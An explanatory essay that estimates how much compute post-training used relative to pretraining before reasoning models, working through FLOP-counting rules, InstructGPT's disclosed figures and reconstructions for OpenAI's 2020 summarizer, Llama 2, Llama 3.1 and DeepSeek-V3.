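# Post-training compute before reasoning models: the estimate of about one percent of pretraining

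## What is compared and how it is counted

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training probably used about one percent as much computation as pretraining, or less, until the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. These models learn to write out their working at length before they answer.

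The one percent figure has circulated mostly as a rule of thumb. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the fine-tuning cost of a wide range of add-on techniques is typically under one percent of the original training cost. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), a newsletter piece from Epoch AI, gives the ratio of pretraining to post-training compute as a hundred to one for most models until recently, without a source or calculation. Checking the figure requires a method of counting operations that works for every training stage, and several decisions about what to include, which can change the result much more than the arithmetic does.

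### The stages in order

Pretraining takes the longest. The computer gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual token, and slightly adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large model) to improve the prediction. The resulting network can continue any text, but it may well continue a question with more questions.

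Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same training procedure as pretraining, but on example prompts paired with good answers, often produced by hired writers. The data set is tiny compared with the pretraining text, and developers commonly train on it several times.

Next, the developers ask people to compare several answers to the same prompt, and train a separate model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with the last layer changed to output a single score.

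The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When the reward model is learned from human comparisons, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). InstructGPT, the instruction-following model that OpenAI described in 2022, used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also trains a value model to predict how well an unfinished answer will score. Training also uses a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and subtracts a penalty when the model's outputs drift away from the copy's, as measured by KL divergence. Some developers also add ordinary pretraining text to the updates, called a pretraining mix, so that the model does not lose earlier abilities.

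The reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models often replaces the reward model with a program that, for instance, runs tests on code or compares a numerical answer with the correct one.

### Two counting rules

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

When a token passes through a network of N parameters, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, which is all a model needs to read or write text, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which traces the error back through the network to find how each parameter should change. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, each layer needs two calculations in this pass, one for its own weights and one to pass the error to the layer below. Each calculation takes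 about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about 4N FLOP per token, for a total of about 6N. Updating the parameters adds little because it happens only once for a large batch of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the 6N rule, as did the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

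Both papers leave out most of the compute used by attention, the operation by which a token draws on the tokens before it. That compute grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, puts it at 6cdL FLOP per training token, for a text of c tokens and a network of L layers, each d numbers wide. With the usual layer shape, N is about 12Ld², so attention adds a fraction c/(12d) to the 6N. For a width of 5,000 and texts of 2,000 tokens, that is about 3 percent. At 60,000 tokens, attention takes as much compute as everything else together. The simple rule is therefore fine for the short answers of earlier assistants but becomes less reliable for very long chains of reasoning.

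Reinforcement learning mixes forward passes and training passes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, who took small chess-playing language models through all the stages, counted 2N to generate each token of an answer, 2N for the reference copy to read it and 6N to update the model: 10N per token, or 8N without a reference copy. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) has the same 8N, plus a separate 6N for each token of mixed-in data. Neither formula includes a reward model or a value model. If PPO uses both, and both are as large as the model in training, the two rules give, for each token:

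- 2N to generate it
- 2N for the reference copy to read it
- 2N for the reward model to score it
- 2N for the value model's prediction
- 6N to update the model
- 6N to update the value model

The total is 20N. If PPO trains on the same batch of answers more than once, each additional round adds 12N. If the reward and value models are a tenth the size of the policy model, the total falls from 20N to 11N. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, similarly divides compute into generation, updates and scoring, and finds that scoring uses almost none of it when rewards are rule-based.

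### The share, with an invented example

Write P for the number of pretraining tokens, F for the fine-tuning tokens, R for the tokens on which the reward model trains, M for the pretraining mix, and A for the tokens of the answers in reinforcement learning, prompts included. A text that the model goes over three times counts three times. If each token of A costs kN, with k somewhere between 8 and 20, then

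share = (6NF + 6NR + 6NM + kNA) / 6NP = (F + R + M + kA/6) / P

The parameter count N cancels, so the token counts alone are enough to calculate the share, as long as every stage uses a model of the same size. A smaller reward model needs its own N in the calculation. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only part of the network, N is the number of parameters in that part. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the rulebook for its database of models, uses this convention, and N still cancels.

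Suppose a hypothetical model has 10 billion parameters and is pretrained on one trillion tokens. Its developers fine-tune it on 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, making three passes over the data. They train a reward model of the same size on 100,000 pairs of answers, where each answer and its prompt total 500 tokens. During reinforcement learning, the model writes 500,000 answers, again 500 tokens each with the prompt. These are counted at the full PPO rate of 20N per token, and the developers mix in an equal amount of pretraining text.

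| Stage | Tokens | FLOP per token | FLOP | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 trillion | 6N | 6 × 10²² | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30 million | 6N | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.003% |
| Reward model training | 100 million | 6N | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.010% |
| Reinforcement learning | 250 million | 20N | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.083% |
| Pretraining mix | 250 million | 6N | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.025% |
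| All post-training | 630 million | | 7.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.12% |

Papers of the period often use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining takes 694 petaflop/s-days and post-training takes 0.84. The token formula gives the same ratio, 0.12 percent, without using the 10 billion parameter count. For post-training to reach one percent, with the other stages unchanged and the mix growing in proportion, the model would have to write about 4.6 million answers instead of 500,000.

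### Choices that move the number

Where pretraining ends depends partly on how stages are labeled. Epoch AI records fine-tuning in a separate column, and counts a stage as fine-tuning if the developers describe it that way or if it is a separate phase that clearly uses a finished pretrained model. Some pipelines have a stage in between, called midtraining, in which the model keeps predicting the next token but on selected text. Midtraining the invented model on ten billion tokens, one percent of its pretraining text, would take about eight times as much compute as all of its post-training, so the result largely depends on whether midtraining is counted as pretraining or post-training.

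The post-training share usually counts only the final runs that produced the released model, and Epoch AI makes the same restriction when it compares models' training compute. This excludes failed and exploratory runs from both the numerator and the denominator. If the developers pretrained the invented model once but ran the whole post-training recipe twenty times, counting every attempt would give 2.4 percent. Counting pretraining trials would lower the share, so it is not obvious in advance whether excluding all these runs makes the estimate too high or too low.

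It is harder to decide whether to count generated training data and helper models, and proposed rules for regulators differ widely. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to models above a compute threshold, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what developers should count towards it. The total includes the forward passes that generate non-public training data, even if some of that data is discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Developers may leave out exploratory research, the training of reward and value models, and the training of a teacher model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) instead propose counting all the compute a developer uses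 upstream of the final system, including for teacher models, with exceptions for openly available resources and for work that only reduces risks to society. Otherwise, they argue, a developer can make a model's total look smaller by moving compute into a different model.

For the invented model, leaving out the training of the reward and value models lowers the share only from 0.12 percent to 0.09. Including a teacher model can change it far more. Suppose a model of 100 billion parameters wrote the 20,000 fine-tuning examples and the developers kept one draft in ten. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts sampled and trained tokens separately, at 2N FLOP for each token sampled and 6N for each token trained on. By that method, generating the drafts takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, eleven times as much as the fine-tuning itself, and raises the share from 0.12 to 0.15 percent. Adding the teacher's own pretraining,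 also on a trillion tokens, would bring post-training to ten times the model's pretraining. That would not be a sensible figure for the model's post-training share, but the teacher's pretraining did contribute to the result, and leaving it out understates the compute needed to build a distilled model.

Compute can also be counted in GPU-hours, as many developers report it. One GPU-hour is one processor in use for one hour. The European Commission converts this to operations by multiplying the number of processors, the seconds of use, the peak speed and the utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed that the processors reach. Epoch AI takes 30 to 50 percent utilization as typical for large training runs, but prefers to count operations directly where it can, since utilization is often a guess. Utilization also differs between pretraining and post-training. When a model generates an answer,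 it has to fetch its weights from memory for each token, which can leave much of a processor idle. If pretraining reaches 40 percent of peak speed and post-training 10 percent on the same hardware, the post-training share in the invented example rises from 0.12 percent in FLOP to 0.49 percent in GPU-hours. Shen and colleagues chose FLOP for this reason, while granting that time is the better measure of realized cost.

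The gap can be much wider when the comparison is in money. Casper and colleagues note that data from people is expensive but uses no compute, whereas machine-generated data is cheap but compute-heavy. On processors with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the hypothetical pretraining run takes about 42,000 GPU-hours, or about $83,000 at $2 an hour. The 100,000 human comparisons cost $100,000 at a dollar each. So for the same model, post-training can be an eighth of a percent of pretraining in operations and well over 100 percent in dollars, with both figures correct.

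The compute estimates also contain error. Epoch AI labels a compute figure "confident" when it expects the true value to be within a factor of three. If post-training and pretraining compute were estimated independently, and the two estimates were off by a factor of three in opposite directions, a reported one percent could actually be as low as 0.11 percent or as high as 9 percent. An error in N cancels if it changes both estimates by the same factor.

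The last choice is the denominator. Davidson and colleagues express post-training as a share of pretraining, while Shen and colleagues report reinforcement learning as a share of all training. A share s of pretraining equals s/(1 + s) of the total. The difference is negligible at one percent of pretraining, which is 0.99 percent of the total, but it grows with the share. Post-training that uses 25 percent as much compute as pretraining makes up 20 percent of the total, and post-training that uses as much compute as pretraining makes up 50 percent.

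## InstructGPT's published compute figures, step by step

OpenAI disclosed the compute behind InstructGPT, so its post-training share can be calculated without guessing the model's size or training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, each built on a GPT-3 model of the same size, and gives compute figures for the largest. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning with PPO and a pretraining mix (PPO-ptx) took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

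The fine-tuned model therefore has a post-training share of 0.13 percent. The PPO-ptx model, which is normally what "InstructGPT" means, has a share of 1.65 percent. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022), puts the training at less than 2 percent of pretraining in both compute and data, and OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) repeats the compute figure. These figures are for the research models. The versions OpenAI offered to customers were trained on the same human feedback with a slightly different method.

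The 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days went into training different models, so their sum isn't the compute used for either one. The 4.9 figure covers a supervised model that was trained for 16 passes over the example answers and served as a baseline in the evaluations. The RLHF model started from a separate copy of GPT-3, which OpenAI fine-tuned for only two passes over the same examples, with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in. Supervised models contributed indirectly by writing most of the answers that people ranked for the reward model. Adding the two figures gives 64.9 petaflop/s-days, or 1.78 percent of GPT-3's pretraining compute, which is still under OpenAI's 2 percent.

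### Rebuilding the fine-tuning figure

OpenAI published these totals without a calculation, but the paper's appendix lists enough of the settings to reconstruct both with the counting rules for forward and training passes. For the denominator, GPT-3's pretraining compute, the rules give almost exactly the published 3,640 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained on 300 billion tokens. At 6N FLOP per token, that makes 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,646 petaflop/s-days.

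The supervised fine-tuning set held 12,725 prompts with example answers, and the model trained on it for 16 passes, which makes 203,600 examples counting repeats. GPT-3's context window holds at most 2,048 tokens. If every example filled that window, the model trained on 417 million tokens, which takes 5.1 petaflop/s-days, compared with the published figure of 4.9.

Most of the examples were much shorter, however. The prompts averaged 408 tokens and the answers about 44, since many prompts included several solved examples and needed only a brief reply. At those lengths, fine-tuning would have taken 1.1 petaflop/s-days, or 0.03 percent of pretraining. The figure of 4.9 petaflop/s-days requires counting each reading of an example as about 1,980 tokens. OpenAI may have padded short examples with blank positions, which the processors still had to work through, or it may have calculated the figure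 as if every example filled the context window. Either way, the published 0.13 percent is probably about four times the compute that the text itself required.

### Rebuilding the reinforcement learning figure

During reinforcement learning, the model wrote 256,000 answers to about 31,000 different prompts, or about eight per prompt, and trained on each batch once. For every answer, OpenAI added eight examples of pretraining text, about two million in all. The reward model and the value model each had 6 billion parameters.

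The reconstruction below again assumes that every answer, together with its prompt, fills the 2,048-token window, and that every pretraining example does too.

| Part of the run | Tokens | FLOP per token | Petaflop/s-days | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 524 million | 2 × 175 billion | 2.1 | 0.06% |
| Reading by the frozen reference copy | 524 million | 2 × 175 billion | 2.1 | 0.06% |
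| Updating the model | 524 million | 6 × 175 billion | 6.4 | 0.17% |
| Reward and value models | 524 million | 10 × 6 billion | 0.4 | 0.01% |
| Reinforcement learning proper | | | 11.0 | 0.30% |
| Pretraining mix | 4.19 billion | 6 × 175 billion | 51.0 | 1.40% |
| Whole run | | | 62.0 | 1.70% |

The total is about 3 percent above the published 60 petaflop/s-days. The initial two-pass fine-tune would add about 0.7 petaflop/s-days at full length, and training the reward model would add another 0.1 to 0.3, depending on how many answers people ranked for each prompt. Counting attention would add about 1.4 percent to the compute per token in a model as wide as GPT-3, but it would barely change the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute because pretraining used the same architecture.

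A match this close doesn't establish what OpenAI counted. The updates to the main model and the mix alone come to 57.3 petaflop/s-days, and one extra forward pass over the answers brings that to 59.5, which also rounds to 60. It seems safe to conclude that the mix used most of the compute. If the pretraining examples had filled only half the window, the whole run would have taken about 36 petaflop/s-days, far below the published figure.

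The estimate of 11 petaflop/s-days for the reinforcement learning itself is much less certain, because it depends on the length of the answers, and Ouyang and colleagues give no average. The prompts averaged 166 tokens, and OpenAI capped answers at about a thousand. Even if every answer had reached the cap, prompt and answer together would have averaged about 1,190 tokens, and this part of the run would have needed 6.4 petaflop/s-days, or 0.18 percent of pretraining. If the answers averaged 200 tokens, it would have needed about 2 petaflop/s-days, or 0.05 percent.

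Shorter answers change the total much less, since pretraining text is easy to cut into full windows. With 200-token answers, the run takes 53 petaflop/s-days, or 1.45 percent of pretraining. InstructGPT's total share is therefore fairly certain to be around 1.5 percent. Learning from human preferences took at most about 0.3 percent, and possibly several times less.

### A published estimate of 0.31 percent

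In their survey of ways to improve finished models, Davidson and colleagues put InstructGPT's one-time training compute at about 0.31 percent of pretraining compute, less than a fifth of the share OpenAI disclosed.

Their footnotes show how they arrived at the figure. They multiply 13,000 example answers by 16 passes and 2,048 tokens and get 426 million tokens, or 0.14 percent of GPT-3's 300 billion. For reinforcement learning, they multiply 256,000 answers by 2,048 tokens and get 524 million, or 0.17 percent. They also calculate the compute used to train the reward model, which is too small to matter.

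Comparing token counts directly assumes that each reinforcement learning token takes as much compute as a pretraining token, which omits the extra forward passes. The much larger omission is the pretraining mix, which has eight times as many tokens as the answers. Davidson and colleagues also include the 16-pass fine-tune, which the RLHF model did not start from. Adding the mix would bring their estimate to 1.7 percent, close to the disclosed figure.

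Their 0.31 percent is almost identical to the 0.30 percent for reinforcement learning alone in the table above, but theirs includes 0.14 points from supervised fine-tuning. The match is therefore a coincidence and is not evidence for either figure.

### Why OpenAI mixed in pretraining text

OpenAI added the mix because plain PPO made the model worse at other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the abilities a model loses when it is trained to follow its users' wishes. This loss gives developers a reason not to train models that way.

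The table compares the 175-billion-parameter models on four of the public tests. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Each cell gives the score without solved examples in the prompt, then the score with some. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO without the mix | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
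| DROP (F1) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 / 39.9 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |

Plain PPO lowered the model's score by about 20 points on SQuADv2 and about 15 on translation without examples in the prompt. The pretraining mix recovered most of both losses and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Translation scores stayed below GPT-3's with or without examples. On DROP without examples, the mix barely helped, and the score stayed at little more than half of GPT-3's.

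Ouyang and colleagues also tested a stronger KL penalty, which would have needed less compute than mixing in pretraining text because PPO already required the reference copy and the penalty required no extra text. They raised the penalty to a hundred times its normal strength on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP remained and the reward fell sharply. Holding the model near its starting point evidently limited what it could learn from the reward but did not protect these abilities, whereas continued training on pretraining text did.

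The amount of text was a compromise. With four pretraining examples per answer, the model's predictions of ordinary text often got worse as training went on. Preliminary runs with 32 examples produced better human ratings, but took several times as long. OpenAI settled on eight. If the other settings of the 175-billion-parameter run stay the same, the choice changes the post-training share as follows:

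| Pretraining examples per answer | Compute for the mix (petaflop/s-days) | Whole run | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 25 | 36 | 1.0% |
| 8 (the setting used) | 51 | 62 | 1.7% |
| 32 | 204 | 215 | 5.9% |

All four runs would learn from the same number of answers and the same human rankings. Much of the 1.65 percent is therefore compute spent on preserving what GPT-3 could already do. A developer who skipped the pretraining mix, or replaced it with something that used less compute, could report a share one-fifth as large for the same amount of preference training.

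More preference training would also have raised the share, but OpenAI found no benefit beyond 256,000 answers when it trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model with pretraining data mixed in. At 512,000 answers, the model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 had fallen slightly below GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues leave open whether more prompts or a larger model would change this.

### How a small reward model kept PPO cheap

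The reward and value models, with 6 billion parameters each, together account for only 0.4 of the roughly 11 petaflop/s-days that the reinforcement learning itself would take at full length. If they had also had 175 billion parameters each, the total would have been about 21.

Using a smaller reward model also took much less compute. People ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model made one pass over these rankings. At full length, this takes at most 0.3 petaflop/s-days for a 6-billion-parameter model, compared with up to 7 for one with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI also saved compute by processing all the answers to a prompt together. Nine ranked answers form 36 pairs, and each answer belongs to eight of them, so processing the pairs separately would have meant processing each answer eight times. Separate processing also made the reward model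 overfit.

InstructGPT used a smaller reward model partly to save compute and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one was less stable. The larger model could in principle predict people's choices better, but the instability made it a poor starting point for the value model. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong results after PPO. Judging an answer apparently needed far less capacity than writing it, at least for the short, everyday tasks in this data.

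OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for every version of InstructGPT, including the smallest, which has 1.3 billion parameters. For that version, the reward and value models account for about four fifths of the reinforcement learning compute. Including the pretraining data mixed into the run, full-length training comes to about 0.8 petaflop/s-days, compared with 27 for pretraining a model of that size on 300 billion tokens. That is 3 percent, nearly twice the share for the largest model with the same recipe.

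Ouyang and colleagues report in the paper's appendix that the mix doubled training time, and the difference between model sizes may explain that figure. The mix multiplies the operation count by 5.6 for the 175-billion-parameter model, but by only 1.9 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which many of the appendix's experiments used. The smaller multiple fits a doubling well. If training time also doubled at 175 billion parameters, the processors must have worked through the mix nearly five times as fast as through the reinforcement learning, which would then have taken half the time despite being a small part of the operations.

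### What the compute bought

To evaluate the models, OpenAI had its contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, compare answers to prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. In the direct comparison that Ouyang and colleagues also report in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3 percent of the time. When GPT-3 received a carefully written prompt with examples of how to follow instructions, InstructGPT still won 71 ± 4 percent of the comparisons. Labelers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Pretraining and post-training together, that small model had taken about 28 petaflop/s-days, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. (This leaves out pretraining the 6-billion-parameter model behind its reward model, which took roughly another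 125.)

On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3, with made-up information in 21 percent of its answers compared with 41 percent. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respectful language, but showed no improvement on two tests of social bias.

The mix had little effect on the labelers' preferences, so these gains came from the example answers and the rankings. Two comparison models suggest that the kind of data mattered more than the amount of training. OpenAI fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions, and chose the versions trained on 896,000 examples. That is more than four times as many as in the supervised fine-tuning run, counting repeats. Both models did slightly worse than the supervised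 model on customers' prompts, and InstructGPT beat them in 78 and 79 percent of comparisons. Public collections consist mainly of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

### How far the results support OpenAI's conclusion on cost

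Ouyang and colleagues conclude that "the cost of increasing model alignment is modest relative to pretraining." They add that investing in the alignment of existing models is, for now, a better use of resources than training larger ones, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution."

The conclusion holds up well for compute. Ouyang and colleagues extend it to experimental runs without giving a total for them, but the appendix allows a rough check. OpenAI tried five learning rates for supervised fine-tuning at 175 billion parameters, three for the model from which reinforcement learning started, and two for PPO. If all these runs had gone to full length with the mix, they would have taken about 147 petaflop/s-days, or 4 percent of pretraining. This excludes work on smaller models and any abandoned attempts. The conclusion also covers the cost of human data, which the paper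 does not quantify. In August 2022, OpenAI put it at about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

The claim that alignment was a better investment than size is harder to assess, because it rests on which responses labelers preferred for a particular set of prompts. Most of these prompts came from people already using earlier InstructGPT models, so their style suited InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were much the same, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. New labelers who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labelers did, so the model is unlikely to have merely learned the tastes of its 40 or so trainers. But the new labelers came from the same contracting firms, and both groups had to guess what customers wanted because neither had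 written the prompts.

The comparison with a hundredfold increase in size is also less impressive than it sounds. Davidson and colleagues express such results as a "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more pretraining compute would produce the same improvement. For InstructGPT on customers' prompts, they estimate a gain of more than 3,900, the product of more than 30 for supervised fine-tuning and more than 130 for RLHF. But they also find that a well-written prompt, with no training, improved GPT-3's ratings by more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Evidently size mattered very little on this test, probably because a larger GPT-3 still continued the text rather than carrying out the request. Almost anything that made the model attempt the task would therefore look equivalent to an enormous amount of pretraining.

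Davidson and colleagues call the figure overly optimistic because it is based on human preference, which the reinforcement learning had optimized. They find little or no gain on most public tests. They name three exceptions, where the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and two sets of texts to summarize. The summarization evidence is weaker than it appears, because Ouyang and colleagues' results table has identical scores for both sets in all twelve columns, presumably through a copying error.

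In the January announcement, OpenAI suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of pretraining and so could teach the model little that was new. The reconstruction strengthens this argument, since most of that compute went to further training on pretraining text. InstructGPT also followed instructions about code and in languages other than English, both of which were rare in its fine-tuning data, so it must have drawn on what it learned in pretraining. Still, a small amount of compute is only indirect evidence about what a model has learned, and the argument is weaker for any model whose post-training used a larger share.

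Customers' choices offer some evidence from outside the labeling project. By August 2022, OpenAI reported that customers on average preferred InstructGPT to the pretrained models, but some found its writing significantly less creative. OpenAI had not noticed this loss on the public benchmarks.

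## Other models whose post-training can be counted, 2020 to 2024

InstructGPT's 1.65 percent comes from a single training recipe, and most of that compute went to a pretraining mix that other developers may not have used. Few other models of the period are documented in enough detail to compare. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives nearly every setting of an earlier OpenAI project. Meta published some of the necessary numbers in *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the Chinese company DeepSeek listed its processor time by stage in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

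| Model | Date | Pretraining | Post-training | Share | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarizer, 6.7B | September 2020 | 0.8–1.2 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.8–2.7% | FLOP | Calculated from settings |
| InstructGPT, 175B | January 2022 | 3,640 | 60 | 1.65% | Petaflop/s-days | Disclosed |
| Llama 2, 70B | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10²³ | At most 4.3 × 10²¹, plus rejection sampling | At most 0.5%, plus rejection sampling | FLOP | Calculated upper bound |
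| Llama 3.1, 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No total published | Probably under 1%, without helper models | FLOP | Pretraining disclosed, share inferred |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2,664,000 | 5,000 | 0.19% | GPU-hours (Nvidia H800) | Disclosed |

In rejection sampling, the model generates several answers to each prompt and is then trained on the one the reward model scores highest. Meta doesn't say how many answers it generated this way for Llama 2, so that part of the row is unknown.

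InstructGPT's ratio of post-training to pretraining compute looks higher than is typical. The ratio is above one percent for both OpenAI models. It is probably below one percent for the later models, unless the count includes the other models that helped train them.

### The 2020 summarizer, worked in full

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using much the same sequence of stages that was later used for InstructGPT. The models could only summarize, so they weren't assistants, but their reported settings are complete enough to calculate post-training compute as a share of pretraining compute.

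The model has 6.7 billion parameters and was pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 0.80 × 10²² to 1.21 × 10²² FLOP.

OpenAI padded shorter posts to 512 tokens and limited summaries to 48, so a post and its summary took up at most 560 tokens. The model generated one million summaries during reinforcement learning. The reward and value models were as large as the model being trained, and PPO went over each batch four times. The first pass therefore takes 20N FLOPs per token and the other three take 12N each, or 56N in total.

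| Stage | Tokens | FLOP per token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, about 117,000 posts | 66 million | 6N | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Reward model, 64,832 pairs of summaries | 73 million | 6N | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 million summaries | 560 million | 56N | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |
| All post-training | | | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |

Post-training compute totals 1.8 percent of pretraining compute if the model was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, and 2.7 percent if on 200 billion. Reinforcement learning accounts for 97 percent of the total, mostly because of the repeated updates on each batch. With a single pass over each batch, as in InstructGPT, the total would have been 0.7 to 1.0 percent.

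Stiennon and colleagues also report that the reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, and they list this among their method's limitations. Dividing the operations by that time gives 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP a second per processor. If OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, a common choice at the time with a peak of about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, the processors ran at about 6 percent of their peak speed. Pretraining on the same hardware at 30 percent of peak would have taken 2,500 to 3,700 GPU-days. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taken around 10 percent as much processor time as pretraining, even though it used only about 2 percent as many operations. This estimate depends on a guess about the hardware, but the run seems unlikely to have been efficient.

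### Bounds for Llama 2

Meta pretrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, using 1,720,320 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours. It then trained five successive RLHF versions of the chat model, using only rejection sampling for the first four and adding PPO for the fifth.

PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours. Meta doesn't say how many GPUs it used, so the running time gives only a loose limit on the compute. Meta would have needed about 470 GPUs to use one percent of the pretraining GPU-hours in 37 hours.

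Counting tokens gives a tighter limit. Each iteration used 512 answers, so 400 iterations used 204,800. If each prompt and answer together filled the 4,096-token window, the model processed 839 million tokens. Meta scored answers with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. If both reward models and a value model were full size, and PPO made one pass over each batch, each token would take 22N FLOPs. PPO would then use at most 0.15 percent of pretraining compute. Meta's own preference data averaged about 800 tokens per example, and at that length the figure would be 0.03 percent.

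Training the reward models probably took more compute than PPO. The full collection held 2.9 million comparisons, about half from Meta's own annotators, and each comparison contained two texts of about 600 tokens. If both reward models had 70 billion parameters and trained on the entire collection once, they would have used 0.35 percent of pretraining compute, but each actually trained on only part of the collection. Supervised fine-tuning for two epochs on 27,540 examples adds at most 0.01 percent, excluding some public data that Meta started with.

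These limits add up to about 0.5 percent. Rejection sampling could push the final version above one percent, but only if Meta generated a very large number of answers. Writing a token takes 2N FLOP and scoring it with both reward models takes 4N, so at 800 tokens per answer, the remaining half a percent would cover about 12 million answers. That is 100 answers to each of 120,000 prompts, which is a large number but not an unreasonable one.

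Meta set aside millions of supervised fine-tuning examples from outside collections because a few thousand better ones improved the results. It also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written, and moved its annotation effort to comparing answers.

### Llama 3.1 and its helper models

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens. One percent of that compute is equivalent to training on 156 billion tokens. Meta gives no total for post-training, but describes several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, each followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without reinforcement learning.

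The fine-tuning data included more than 2.7 million machine-written coding examples. Even if each had been 8,192 tokens long, far longer than most coding exercises, one pass over them would have taken 0.14 percent of pretraining compute.

Choosing the examples can take more compute than training on them. For each prompt, the latest model typically generated 10 to 30 answers, and Meta kept the best. With 30 answers and a full-size reward model, generating and scoring took 120N of compute for each token Meta kept, as much as 20 training passes over that token. A million prompts with 1,000-token answers would still add just 0.13 percent of pretraining compute. Meta would have needed nearly eight million such prompts to reach one percent by sampling alone, so post-training probably took less than one percent, though the published numbers don't prove it.

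The count is much higher if it includes the "code expert". Meta split off a copy of the model during pretraining, trained it on another trillion tokens, more than 85 percent of them code, and then gave it its own post-training. Meta used the expert to collect better human annotations and write candidate answers to coding prompts. If the expert had all 405 billion parameters, the extra trillion tokens took 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 6.4 percent of the main model's pretraining compute. If it had 70 billion, the figure would be 1.1 percent. Meta trained a multilingual expert in a similar way but did not say how many tokens it used. Under the rule Casper and colleagues propose, all this compute would count towards the finished model.

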